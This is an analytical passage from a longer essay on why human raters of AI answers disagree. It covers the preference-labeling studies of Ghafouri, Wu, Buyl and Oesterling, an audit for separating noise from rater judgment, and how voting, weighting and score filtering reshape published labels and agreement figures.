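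Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to preference data by distinguishing four kinds of response: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, artifacts of the measurement (such as a misunderstood task) and genuine preferences. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people rated from 1 to 100, they found 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

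These proportions are weak evidence about labels in general, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent and relied partly on their own view of whether an exchange gave anyone a reason to have a preference. Better evidence comes from their second dataset, PluriHarms, which contains pairs of prompts that ask for essentially the same thing in different words. Raters scored each prompt for harm from 0 to 100. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

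Removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for harm on 18.6% of prompts. These raters tended to find less harm; the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Their errors therefore did not cancel out, as symmetrical errors mostly would, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this noise biased the results towards permissiveness.

Part of that correlation may arise simply because a rater who gives almost every prompt 95 out of 100 has less room to be inconsistent than one who uses the middle of the scale. Filtering by consistency could then remove raters with moderate views along with those who were guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that such filtering produces a better reward model.

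In Wu's (2026) *Aligning to Illusions*, fifty people compared AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it before they gave their explanation. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these trials. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

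The experiment casts doubt on Razeghi's proposal that raters record their reasons. If people can readily defend a choice they never made, a rater's written reason may not be why they chose the label. But the experiment does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. People can forget which answer they chose even if they had a good reason at the time, and some participants wrote explanations that fitted their original choice better than the answer on the screen.

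Developers could easily overlook this much noise. Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Checks that separate the explanations

Noise is therefore a third explanation for disagreement, alongside imperfect obedience and independent judgment. A developer can tell the three apart with four checks, each of which should give different results depending on the explanation.

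| Check | Obedience with slips | Rater's own judgment | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item with the same rater | Usually the same label | The same label | Often a different label |
| Compare with gold labels | Scattered errors, which voting reduces | Repeated departures in one direction | Matches near chance where raters guess |
| Revise the guideline | Labels follow the revision | Labels stay much as they were | Labels vary as before |
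| Look for patterns by person | Few | Clear | Few |

Repeating items is the most direct test for noise. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. They were choosing answers for themselves, so they had no developer's policy to misread. Some may have switched to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice, in which case 68% slightly understates their consistency.

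Two raters with the same tastes and error rates would agree with each other as often as each agreed with their own earlier labels. Only the gap between those two figures is evidence that the raters differ. If InstructGPT's contractors had been as inconsistent as these ten people, noise alone could explain why they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues did not report having contractors label the same items twice, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they were that inconsistent.

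Other tasks give the opposite result. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were. Alpha was 0.373 for overall similarity, but the same people gave stable ratings when they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. They disagreed because they had different ideas of similarity, so more careful work would not have removed the disagreement.

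Gold labels can help distinguish slips from guesses. In the example of 73% agreement, raters who slip would match the gold labels 84% of the time, while raters who guess at random on unsettled pairs would match them only 73% of the time. But pairs with a credible gold label are hard to find. If researchers agree on only 65% of the hardest comparisons, many of those comparisons have no agreed answer to test raters against, and raters are most likely to have discretion on those.

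A developer can learn why raters disagree by changing the guidelines or the question, if it allows for the effect of wording. Röttger and colleagues' detailed criteria for hateful posts removed most of the disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Some of the disagreement on overall preference therefore probably came from weighing helpfulness against safety differently. But even a revision that keeps the meaning can affect labels. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. A change in kappa of less than about 0.1 may therefore reflect the new wording rather than the new policy.

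The last check is whether the same people keep disagreeing in the same way. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic from random variation. Only systematic differences between annotators are good evidence of personal judgment, and they also make it possible to model individual raters.

The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study showed such differences, with average scores for the same quality differing by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Alpha for one quality was −0.203. Random errors push alpha towards zero, so a value that far below zero suggests that the psychiatrists disagreed systematically. In interviews, one put safety first, another wanted to keep the user engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where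 a developer would probably most want a consistent policy. A study of three people can show that principled disagreement exists among experts, but not how common it is.

Consistent differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's labels, but this figure reflects only how lenient each physician was overall. Two physicians could be equally strict overall and still disagree every time a reply mentions a frightening diagnosis. In Borgohain and Mariathas' analysis, such disagreements are part of the 81.8% of variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explains, along with any inconsistency in each physician's own labels.

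A rater can also be consistent and still misunderstand the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, and that repeating items will not reveal the difference. Suppose a rater always ranks the soothing reply to the tired user above the alarming one. The developer could add a sentence saying that a helpful answer must not offer false comfort, and show the rater similar pairs. If the rater now prefers the alarming replies, the earlier labels were probably an attempt to follow the guidelines. If the rater understands the new sentence and still prefers the soothing replies, the labels reflect the rater's own view of what a tired user needs.

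## Measuring how much raters decide for themselves

Most checks that separate slips, noise and personal judgment require new labels, but two recent methods can work with labels a developer already has. Buyl and colleagues compare each label with a list of principles to see which labels the principles could explain. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) start from the labels and work out what rules each rater seems to follow.

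### Sorting pairs by what the principles favour

Buyl and colleagues need a list of principles, such as "be helpful" or "reject cruelty", and a judge that decides which of two answers follows each principle better. They call this judge an oracle, because the method assumes that its verdicts are correct. Every pair of answers then falls into one of three classes:

- consensus, where at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other
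- conflict, where at least two principles favour different answers
- indifference, where no principle favours either answer

In one conflict from Anthropic's 2022 data, a user asked how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. The rater preferred a reply about how belief in God might be good for the friend over a question about how the user wanted to persuade them. According to the oracle, "balance both sides" and "avoid harm" favoured the first reply, while "be helpful" and "be obedient" favoured the second.

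Under consensus, the principles determine the label, so the rater has no discretion. In a conflict, the rater has to decide which principle matters more. Under indifference, the rater can choose for any reason, which is close to what Dworkin calls strong discretion.

Two measures follow from this. Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which the rater chose the answer that the principles opposed. Supremacy is how often one principle beats another when the two conflict:

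$$\text{Arbitrariness}=\frac{n_{\text{against}}}{n_{\text{consensus}}},\qquad \text{Supremacy of } c \text{ over } c'=\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_{c'}}$$

Here $n_{\text{consensus}}$ is the number of consensus pairs, and $n_{\text{against}}$ is the number of those where the rater went against the consensus. Among pairs where principles $c$ and $c'$ conflict, the rater sided with $c$ in $n_c$ of them and with $c'$ in $n_{c'}$.

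Suppose a rater compares ten pairs of answers to health questions, and the developer has three principles: be accurate, refer the user to an expert, and reassure the user. The table shows which answer, A or B, each principle favours.

| Pair | Accuracy | Referral | Reassurance | Class | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | – | Consensus | A |
| 2 | B | – | – | Consensus | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | Consensus | A |
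| 4 | – | B | – | Consensus | A |
| 5 | A | – | B | Conflict | A |
| 6 | B | B | A | Conflict | A |
| 7 | B | – | A | Conflict | A |
| 8 | A | A | B | Conflict | B |
| 9 | – | – | – | Indifference | A |
| 10 | – | – | – | Indifference | B |

The rater went against the consensus in one of the four consensus pairs (pair 4), so arbitrariness is 25%. Accuracy and reassurance conflict in pairs 5 to 8, and the rater favored reassurance in three of them, so the supremacy of reassurance over accuracy is 75%. The rater also favored reassurance both times it conflicted with referral.

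Buyl and colleagues use these win rates to rank the principles, much as chess ratings use match results to rank players. They then measure the discrepancy between two judges, which is roughly the share of pairs of principles that the judges rank in opposite orders. This rater ranks reassurance first, then accuracy, then referral. If the developer ranks accuracy first, then reassurance, then referral, the two disagree about one of three pairs, and the discrepancy is 33%. Two unrelated rankings would have a discrepancy of about 50% on average.

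### Results for people and models

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to 2,354 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They used 21 principles, with GPT-4o as the oracle. The principles conflicted in roughly 15% to 20% of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Raters also had discretion in the cases of indifference, so the conflict figure understates how often they had it.

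The next table shows each judge's arbitrariness and the discrepancy between its ranking of principles and the human raters' ranking. Where a cell has two figures for a language model, they are from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Judge | Arbitrariness, Anthropic | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, Anthropic | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
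| Human raters, helpfulness only | – | 20.0% | – | 25.6% |
| Human raters, safety only | – | 14.0% | – | 32.1% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 language model | 66.1%, 67.3% | 48.2%, 50.3% | 69.0%, 71.2% | 51.3%, 51.9% |
| Mistral language model | 8.0%, 9.1% | 58.7%, 60.1% | 39.1%, 43.9% | 42.3%, 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
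| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models learned the human raters' priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with those reward models ranked the principles very differently from the raters. Buyl and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may fail to pass on human discretion.

That conclusion is shaky. The researchers measured a language model's priorities by asking it which of two answers was better, but reinforcement learning had trained it to write answers. A model might learn to write what raters like without getting better at judging other people's answers. The scores also barely changed with training. Llama-3 opposed the consensus in Anthropic's data about two thirds of the time, which is worse than chance, so it may have handled the question badly. Mistral opposed the consensus 9% of the time on one dataset and 60% on the other, although the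 paper's text says that both models did so more than half the time.

### Why these figures do not measure disobedience

Anthropic let its 2022 raters decide for themselves what "harmful" meant, so they had few rules to break. They had never seen the 21 principles used to calculate the 28.9%. Those principles came from Collective Constitutional AI, a later project that asked members of the public what rules a model should follow. The 28.9% is therefore not the rate at which raters broke the rules, though Razeghi comes close to reading it that way in describing labels against a consensus as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles.

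The Peking University raters did have guidelines, but these differed from the 21 principles. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of more than 28 annotators who worked with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The categories include copyright, which none of the principles mentions, but not support for democracy, which is one of the principles.

The project also collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness labels are the clearest sign that the measure can penalise raters for following instructions. A rater told to judge only helpfulness has to ignore whether an answer is cruel or racist, so they will sometimes pick an answer that most of the 21 principles oppose. The measure counts that choice as arbitrary, which probably helps explain why arbitrariness was 20% for helpfulness and 14% for safety.

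A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 are indifferent, as with pair 4 in the invented example. A sensible rater may ignore that principle if it hardly matters to the user's question. The list has nothing on length or format, which Zhang and colleagues found were behind many disagreements.

The amount of conflict likewise depends on which principles are on the list. One of the 21 principles puts the common good above individual rights and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare, so they will conflict on almost any pair of responses where both apply. Buyl and colleagues accept that adding principles would reduce indifference but probably create more conflict.

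The results may also depend on the choice of GPT-4o as the oracle. Its own arbitrariness was below 1% because the researchers compared its choices with its own verdicts on the principles, and another model might have found a different consensus. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six language models apply the same written principles to pairs of answers. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 73% of the time, compared with 80.5% within a single model.

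Suppose a rater always follows a single principle as one of those models applies it, and GPT-4o applies it differently 27% of the time. The rater's arbitrariness would be 27%, close to the figure for Anthropic's raters, even though the rater never departed from the principle. This is only an illustration, because Clifford and colleagues used principles that models had extracted from preference data, which may be harder to apply than the 21 principles. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even judging whether an answer rejects cruelty can require discretion.

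Some of the arbitrariness is probably noise as well. Raters who chose at random on 58% of consensus pairs and followed the principles on the rest would also oppose the consensus about 29% of the time. The reward models trained on Anthropic's data opposed it less often than the raters did, about 22% of the time, perhaps because training averaged out some random choices here too. The rate hardly dropped on the Peking University data.

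Buyl and colleagues' measures are useful for describing what raters favoured, but their results don't establish their conclusion that annotators have "unchecked power" over model behaviour. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty tended to win, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech tended to lose. No principle won every time. This part of the data was about avoiding harm, so the ranking may partly reflect what Anthropic asked of raters.

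The Peking University figures are better evidence that the question shapes raters' priorities. The rankings behind the helpfulness and safety labels differed from the overall ranking by 26% and 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained on these labels for the study, differed from the overall ranking by 22%. Changing the question therefore changed the human ranking at least as much as replacing the raters with Claude would have, which supports the view that raters are the developer's instruments.

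### Inferring a rater's rules from labels

Oesterling and colleagues fit a small, readable model, which they call an Annotator Policy Model, to each rater's labels to predict whether that rater will call a text safe or unsafe. They don't use a list of principles or ask raters for their reasons. Collecting reasons costs money, and raters may invent them after labeling, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers suggests.

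They first record which concepts from a list are present in each text. To build one list, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out safety-related words and phrases from an existing dataset, then merged similar ones, leaving 483 concepts such as weaponry and drug acquisition. For conversations with a chatbot, they used a shorter list of 54, some of which describe what each side is doing, such as "user: seeking information" or "model: changing the subject". Every rater's model uses the same concepts, so differences between the models should reflect how raters judge the same facts.

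They then fit one of two kinds of rule. The first gives each concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" if the weights of the concepts present add up to a high enough total. The second is a list of conditions, any one of which makes a text unsafe. When GPT-4o acted as a rater, for example, its conditions included weaponry on its own, and substances together with harm. Both kinds of rule treat a text as safe unless it contains concepts that count toward "unsafe".

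For the tired user, a rater's fitted policy might be:

$$\text{unsafe} = (\text{says the user is healthy}) \ \text{or}\ (\text{names a grave illness}\ \text{and}\ \text{gives no referral})$$

Under this policy, the soothing reply is unsafe and the alarming one, which tells the user to see a doctor, is safe. Another rater's policy might leave out the part about referrals, which would make the alarming reply unsafe too. A developer comparing the two policies could see exactly where the raters differ.

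The method depends on identifying the concepts correctly, but some of the 54, such as "extreme cruelty" and "model: kind and empathetic", are matters of interpretation. A small language model labeled whether each concept was present, so its labels affect the policy attributed to every rater.

### How well the inferred rules work

Oesterling and colleagues tested the method mainly on five language models acting as raters, because they could question those models again and change their instructions. Across two datasets, the fitted rules predicted the models' labels with 71% to 83% accuracy. The paper's summary reports over 80%, which is true for only some of the models. The lists of conditions also missed from about a fifth to more than half of the texts that a model had called unsafe.

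A test with a known answer went better. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat content about weapons as safe in one role, called Alice, and content about drugs as safe in another, called Bob. They then fitted rules to the labels alone. As expected, the rules unique to Alice were about drugs, and those unique to Bob were about weapons.

They also checked whether the concepts in a rule caused the label. GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that had triggered a rule, for instance by changing instructions for shipping a bomb into instructions for shipping a gift. The raters' new labels matched the rules' predictions for most edited texts. But sometimes GPT-4o left dangerous instructions in place and added a note that they were fictional, so a changed label did not always mean that the concepts in the rule had caused the original one.

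None of these tests used individual human raters. People may be less consistent than language models, and Oesterling and colleagues do not report how accurately the rules predicted each person's labels.

### What 123 people did with 350 conversations

The human labels come from the *DICES Dataset* (2023), in which 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations between users and a chatbot. The users often tried to provoke harmful replies, and raters judged whether the chatbot's response was safe. For each conversation, one rater also gave a gold label, which a pool of five experts checked. The majority of the 123 raters disagreed with the gold label in 34% of conversations. Random mistakes mostly cancel out among so many people, so much of this disagreement must come from something many raters shared.

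Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to each rater's labels and to the gold labels, then examined the rules found only for the rater. They report three kinds of difference.

Some raters misread the task and marked a conversation as unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. This fits the instrument view, since the instructions had settled what to judge, and clearer instructions should fix the error. However, a rater might have understood the task and still thought that a polite reply to a hateful user was unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues accept that their method shows which raters disagree about what, but not why. Carelessness may also explain some of the disagreement, because their 43,050 labels include those from the 19 raters whom the dataset's creators had flagged as unreliable.

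Other raters filled a gap in the policy. When a user said something offensive and the chatbot changed the subject, some raters marked the reply unsafe because they thought the chatbot should have objected. Some also objected to follow-up questions that invited the user to keep talking about a harmful topic. Both kinds of reply were safe according to the gold labels, but the policy did not specify whether changing the subject was good enough. This is the best evidence here for the constituent view, because the raters had to decide what a safe reply was. The experts who checked the gold labels also had to decide this, and their answer had no more support in the policy than the raters' answer did.

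The third difference was between demographic groups. The researchers fitted rules to the majority label within each group. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. If such differences are real, hiring different raters changes the developer's labels. That supports the constituent view's claim about influence, but it doesn't give any group a right to decide. A clearer policy might also remove the difference.

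The evidence about groups is also the weakest. One rule unique to college-educated raters combined four concepts and picked out a conversation in which the chatbot seemed to recommend tea for a cough. There are 316,251 ways to choose four concepts from 54, and only 350 conversations, so some rule will fit almost any odd label. This rule required the chatbot to have refused to answer, which is hard to reconcile with giving advice about tea. Oesterling and colleagues found that the rules unique to a group often applied where that group disagreed with others, but that is a weaker test than predicting labels for new conversations.

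### A discretion audit

A developer could combine the two methods and avoid their main weaknesses by starting from the guidelines its raters used. This audit needs a few hundred recent pairs of answers and at least 20 raters who all label the same pairs.

1. **List the rules in force.** This includes worked examples, later rulings and any order of priority. If the guidelines say that safety outweighs helpfulness, a conflict between the two is already settled, although Buyl's method would count it as a conflict.

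2. **Find out which pairs the guidelines settle.** Several people who know the guidelines well should judge each pair independently, without giving their own preference. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask readers both whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. The developer can adapt this by asking whether the guidelines give a reason to prefer answer A, and whether they give a reason to prefer answer B. Two yeses indicate a conflict, and two noes mean that the guidelines are silent.

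3. **Collect the raters' labels, and repeat some of them.** Each rater should see perhaps a fifth of the pairs again a few weeks later, so that the developer can estimate noise.

4. **Calculate arbitrariness and supremacy.** Arbitrariness should cover only the pairs that the guidelines settle. Supremacy should cover only conflicts that they leave open.

5. **Fit a policy to each rater's labels.** The developer should fit it on most of the pairs and test it on the rest, and discard any rule that fails to predict the new labels. It can then compare the rules that survive with rules fitted to the guideline experts' judgments.

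6. **Test the rules that differ.** The developer writes new pairs in which only the relevant feature changes, clarifies the guidelines on that point, and sees whether the raters' choices change.

The measure that Dong and colleagues propose also helps with the second step, because it separates readers who cannot decide from readers who disagree. Let $x_k$ be 1 if reader $k$ thinks the guidelines favour only answer A, 0 if only answer B, and 0.5 if the reader gives the same answer to both questions. With $\ell$ readers, an average of $\bar{x}$ and a variance of $s^2$, the ambiguity of a pair is

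$$4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})=\frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}x_k(1-x_k)+4s^2$$

The sum over readers measures indecision, and $4s^2$ measures disagreement between readers. If two of four readers think the guidelines favour A and two cannot tell, ambiguity is 0.75, of which 0.5 is indecision and 0.25 is disagreement. If two are sure of A and two are sure of B, ambiguity is 1 and all of it is disagreement. Dong and colleagues relied largely on simulated readers, whose scores they compared with human readers' scores in only one policy area, so a developer should use human readers for this step. If experienced readers cannot apply a rule consistently, the developer needs to rewrite it before blaming raters for breaking it. Courts can similarly strike down laws too vague to guide behaviour, as He and colleagues point out.

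Suppose the audit covers 400 pairs, and the guidelines settle 240 of them. On those, raters depart from the guidelines 12% of the time. When they see a pair again, they reverse their earlier choice 15% of the time. If each label has the same independent chance $p$ of being a slip, then

$$2p(1-p)=0.15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.08$$

Slips alone would make raters depart from the guidelines on about 8% of these pairs. To reach the observed 12%, raters must also hold a settled view against the guidelines on about 5% of the pairs. The developer should look for misreadings and objections in that 5% rather than the full 12%.

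The guidelines leave the other 160 pairs open, so raters may be deciding as many as 40% of all pairs themselves. The repeated labels show how much of this is guesswork. Where raters make the same choices when they label a pair again, and the fitted policies predict their choices on new pairs, the raters are supplying standards that the developer never wrote.

The developer still has to decide what to do about each difference. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labeling projects. They distinguish problems caused by error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity, and argue that problems that look alike in the labels often need different remedies. If raters think changing the subject is an unsafe response to a hateful remark, and the guidelines never covered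 the point, retraining them would be the wrong remedy. The developer could write a rule against their view, adopt their view as the rule, or keep leaving the decision to them.

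## Screening, combining and discarding labels

Even if raters supply standards that the developer never wrote, the developer doesn't have to accept them. It chooses who labels, and it can then outvote individual labels, weight them, discard them or refuse to release a model trained on them. A defender of the instrument view can argue that these controls return sole authority to the developer in the end. Whether they do depends on which of the raters' standards each control can detect.

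### Hiring tests, gold labels and dismissal

To screen contractors for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each of two tasks, ranking answers and flagging sensitive texts. They also scored the replies candidates wrote to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6, and made the final choice subjectively from anonymised records.

A 75% cutoff is demanding for rankings, because researchers in OpenAI's earlier summarisation project agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If the InstructGPT researchers agreed at a similar rate, a typical one would have narrowly failed the test. A candidate who passed may have shared the tastes of the researchers who labeled the test pairs, but not necessarily OpenAI's judgment.

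A developer can keep testing raters after hiring them by mixing pairs with gold labels into their work. Suppose raters must match at least 15 of 20 gold labels to pass. A rater who matches the developer on 84% of such pairs will pass about 91% of the time, and one who matches on 60% will pass about 13% of the time. So even a short test removes most people who misread the guidelines.

But the developer can write a credible gold label only where it has a settled answer. Two raters could both pass the test by matching 84% of the gold labels and still hold opposite views on how much an honest warning may frighten a tired user. Screening might affect such cases indirectly, since people who share the developer's judgment on settled pairs may also share its preferences on unsettled ones. The InstructGPT results show little sign of this. The held-out contractors, who took no screening test, preferred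 InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened group. That was an easy comparison, though, and the two groups could have differed more on closer ones.

Developers can also exclude raters for disagreeing with their colleagues. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that the chipmaker NVIDIA built with about 1,000 raters from Scale AI. Scale AI removed the work of raters it considered "untrusted" or whose agreement with others was consistently low. The agreement test compares raters with one another, so on questions the guidelines leave open, it enforces the group's view, which may differ from the developer's.

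### When one rater decides

Most InstructGPT comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor, so voting couldn't correct those labels. Whoever received the tired user's message alone decided the ranking of the answers, unless a researcher happened to recheck it.

It might not matter much which contractor supplied a label. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of an unseen group of contractors almost as well as those of the contractors whose labels they were trained on (69.6% against 72.4%). Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing when tested on the new group.

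However, the figures are averages over all comparisons, many of which were probably easy. If the groups differed on only a fifth of the comparisons, the gap on that fifth would be 14 points. The experiment also replaced screened contractors only with other screened contractors, not with doctors or patients.

Raters can be replaceable and still have a say as a group. In a general election, almost no single ballot changes the result, and a neighbour with similar views could cast it just as well, but the voters still decide who wins. The reward-model test is good evidence that no one group of contractors was steering InstructGPT, but it can't show whether the contractors were steering it together.

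The developer can also influence the labels by choosing who labels which pair. Suppose Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe, and Bob is more likely to call political answers unsafe. Giving Alice the health answer and Bob the political one will tend to produce more "unsafe" labels than the reverse, even though they do the same amount of work and label honestly. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested this idea on the DICES ratings of chatbot safety. They simulated a programme in which 104 people each judged three conversations, with three people judging each conversation. An algorithm used people's past ratings to choose assignments that should raise the number of "unsafe" labels, while keeping the gender mix of each panel fixed.

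A model trained on the resulting labels flagged 72.4% of new conversations as unsafe, compared with 15.6% when the assignments ignored past ratings. With a different set of conversations from the same dataset, the share rose only from 0% to 5.0%, so a developer couldn't count on a large effect. But no rater changed a judgment in either case, so this is strong evidence that selection alone can shape a model.

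Assignment also affects the model when nobody is trying to steer it. In a larger version of the experiment, models trained under different neutral assignments disagreed on 13.3% of decisions on average. Those outcomes depended on which rater happened to get which conversation, and neither the developer nor the pool as a whole had chosen them.

### What a majority vote returns

Suppose the developer pays three people to label each pair and follows the majority. If all three are trying to apply the same standard and each is independently right 84% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, by Condorcet's formula. Voting removes more than half of the errors and brings the labels closer to what the developer wanted.

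Now suppose the guidelines leave the case open, and 60% of the pool would choose the soothing reply to the tired user and 40% the alarming one. The same formula gives the soothing reply a majority about 65% of the time.

| Case | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard, each rater right 84% of the time: correct answer wins | 84% | 93% | Over 99% |
| Open case, pool split 60 to 40: larger side wins | 60% | 65% | 75% |
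| Open case, pool split 60 to 40: smaller side wins | 40% | 35% | 25% |

In the open case, the developer's view has no effect on the result. If its staff would have sided with the 40% on reflection, a single label would match their view 40% of the time, a majority of three would match it only 35% of the time, and adding more raters would lower the rate further. Voting amplifies the raters' leaning, which is the developer's judgment only if the raters were applying it.

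With three labels per pair, a developer can't easily tell the two cases apart. Raters who split 60 to 40 on open pairs will be unanimous on 28% of them by chance, compared with about 60% of pairs in the one-standard case. Unanimity is therefore poor evidence that the guidelines settled a particular pair.

Training can amplify the lean further. If the reward model learns from individual labels, a 60–40 split produces a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. If it learns only from majorities of three, the gap is about 0.61. Reinforcement learning then acts on the gap. Maximising the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the earlier model $\pi_0$ would, if training ran to completion, give

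$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_0\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_0\mid x)}\;e^{\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0))/\beta}$$

With OpenAI's $\beta$ of 0.02, a gap of 0.41 would multiply the odds of the preferred answer by more than 600 million. Real training stops well short of that, but it can still turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time.

Coyne notes that majority rule is thought to bind the losers partly because they may be in the majority on another issue. That reason is weaker in a programme that dismisses raters for often disagreeing with the majority.

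### Weighting raters by their record

A developer can give more weight to raters who seem reliable instead of giving every rater one vote. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) traces many such methods to Dawid and Skene (1979), who proposed estimating raters' error rates and the true labels together. The procedure starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority label. It then estimates how often each rater matches those answers, recomputes the answers with more weight on the raters who match most often, and repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

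In a simple version for two labels, a rater who is right with probability $p$ gets the weight

$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, enough to outvote five raters who are each right 60% of the time. This is sensible when one pharmacist and several laypeople judge a medication dose. But each rater's accuracy has to be estimated from agreement among the raters, so if most of the laypeople share the same mistake, the pharmacist will look unreliable.

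On open questions, the method treats a minority view as error. Suppose the guidelines settle half of the pairs, and everyone labels those correctly. On the other half, a majority of raters always favours reassurance and a minority always favours accuracy. The method will tend to treat the majority's choices as correct, so the minority will appear to be right only half the time. Their weight is then $\log(0.5/0.5)=0$, and their labels have no effect on any pair. Even a developer with no opinion about reassurance may end up with a model trained to favour it. The developer could avoid this by estimating reliability from gold labels alone, but that would measure reliability only on pairs where it has an answer.

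Developers also use these estimates to remove people altogether. Fleisig and colleagues tested three such filters on DICES and on a survey of 207 crowdworkers. Both datasets flagged raters who had failed quality checks, including 40 of the survey's workers. On DICES, two of the filters helped a little when they removed the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of people. On the survey, no filter separated flagged from unflagged workers more accurately than removing nobody did. Removing more people generally made opinions look more uniform and moved the average label away from the unflagged raters' average.

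The filters did badly partly because they were designed on the assumption that careless raters answer at random. Most of the flagged raters answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. Someone who always clicks the most common answer agrees with other raters fairly often, so a filter based on agreement may keep that person and remove a careful rater who disagrees. The 5% limit that Fleisig and colleagues recommend is a rough guide because it is based on only two datasets.

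### Keeping the three labels that agree most

For its later datasets, NVIDIA filtered individual labels as well as raters. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest scores for each pair, dropped the pair if those scores spanned more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average. They did not train reward models on pairs whose average rounded to zero.

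Suppose five people compare the alarming reply with the soothing one and give the scores −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3.

| Scores used | Average | Final label | Pairs of raters who prefer the same reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.4 | 0, so not used in training | 4 of 10 |
| The three that agree most (2, 2, 3) | 2.3 | 2, "the soothing reply is better" | 3 of 3 |

The rule raises agreement from 40% to 100% without anyone changing their mind. The final label doesn't show that the panel was divided, or that two people, who might have been the only doctors on it, strongly preferred the alarming reply.

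This filtering has a large effect on published agreement figures. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used the same procedure and reported weighted kappa at each stage: 0.489 for the raw scores, 0.843 after they kept the closest three scores and dropped the pairs with the widest spreads, and 0.878 after they removed pairs whose average score rounded to zero. That last step removed about 22% of the remaining pairs, including some with a majority preference. For example, scores of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, so the pair is excluded even though two of the three raters preferred the first answer.

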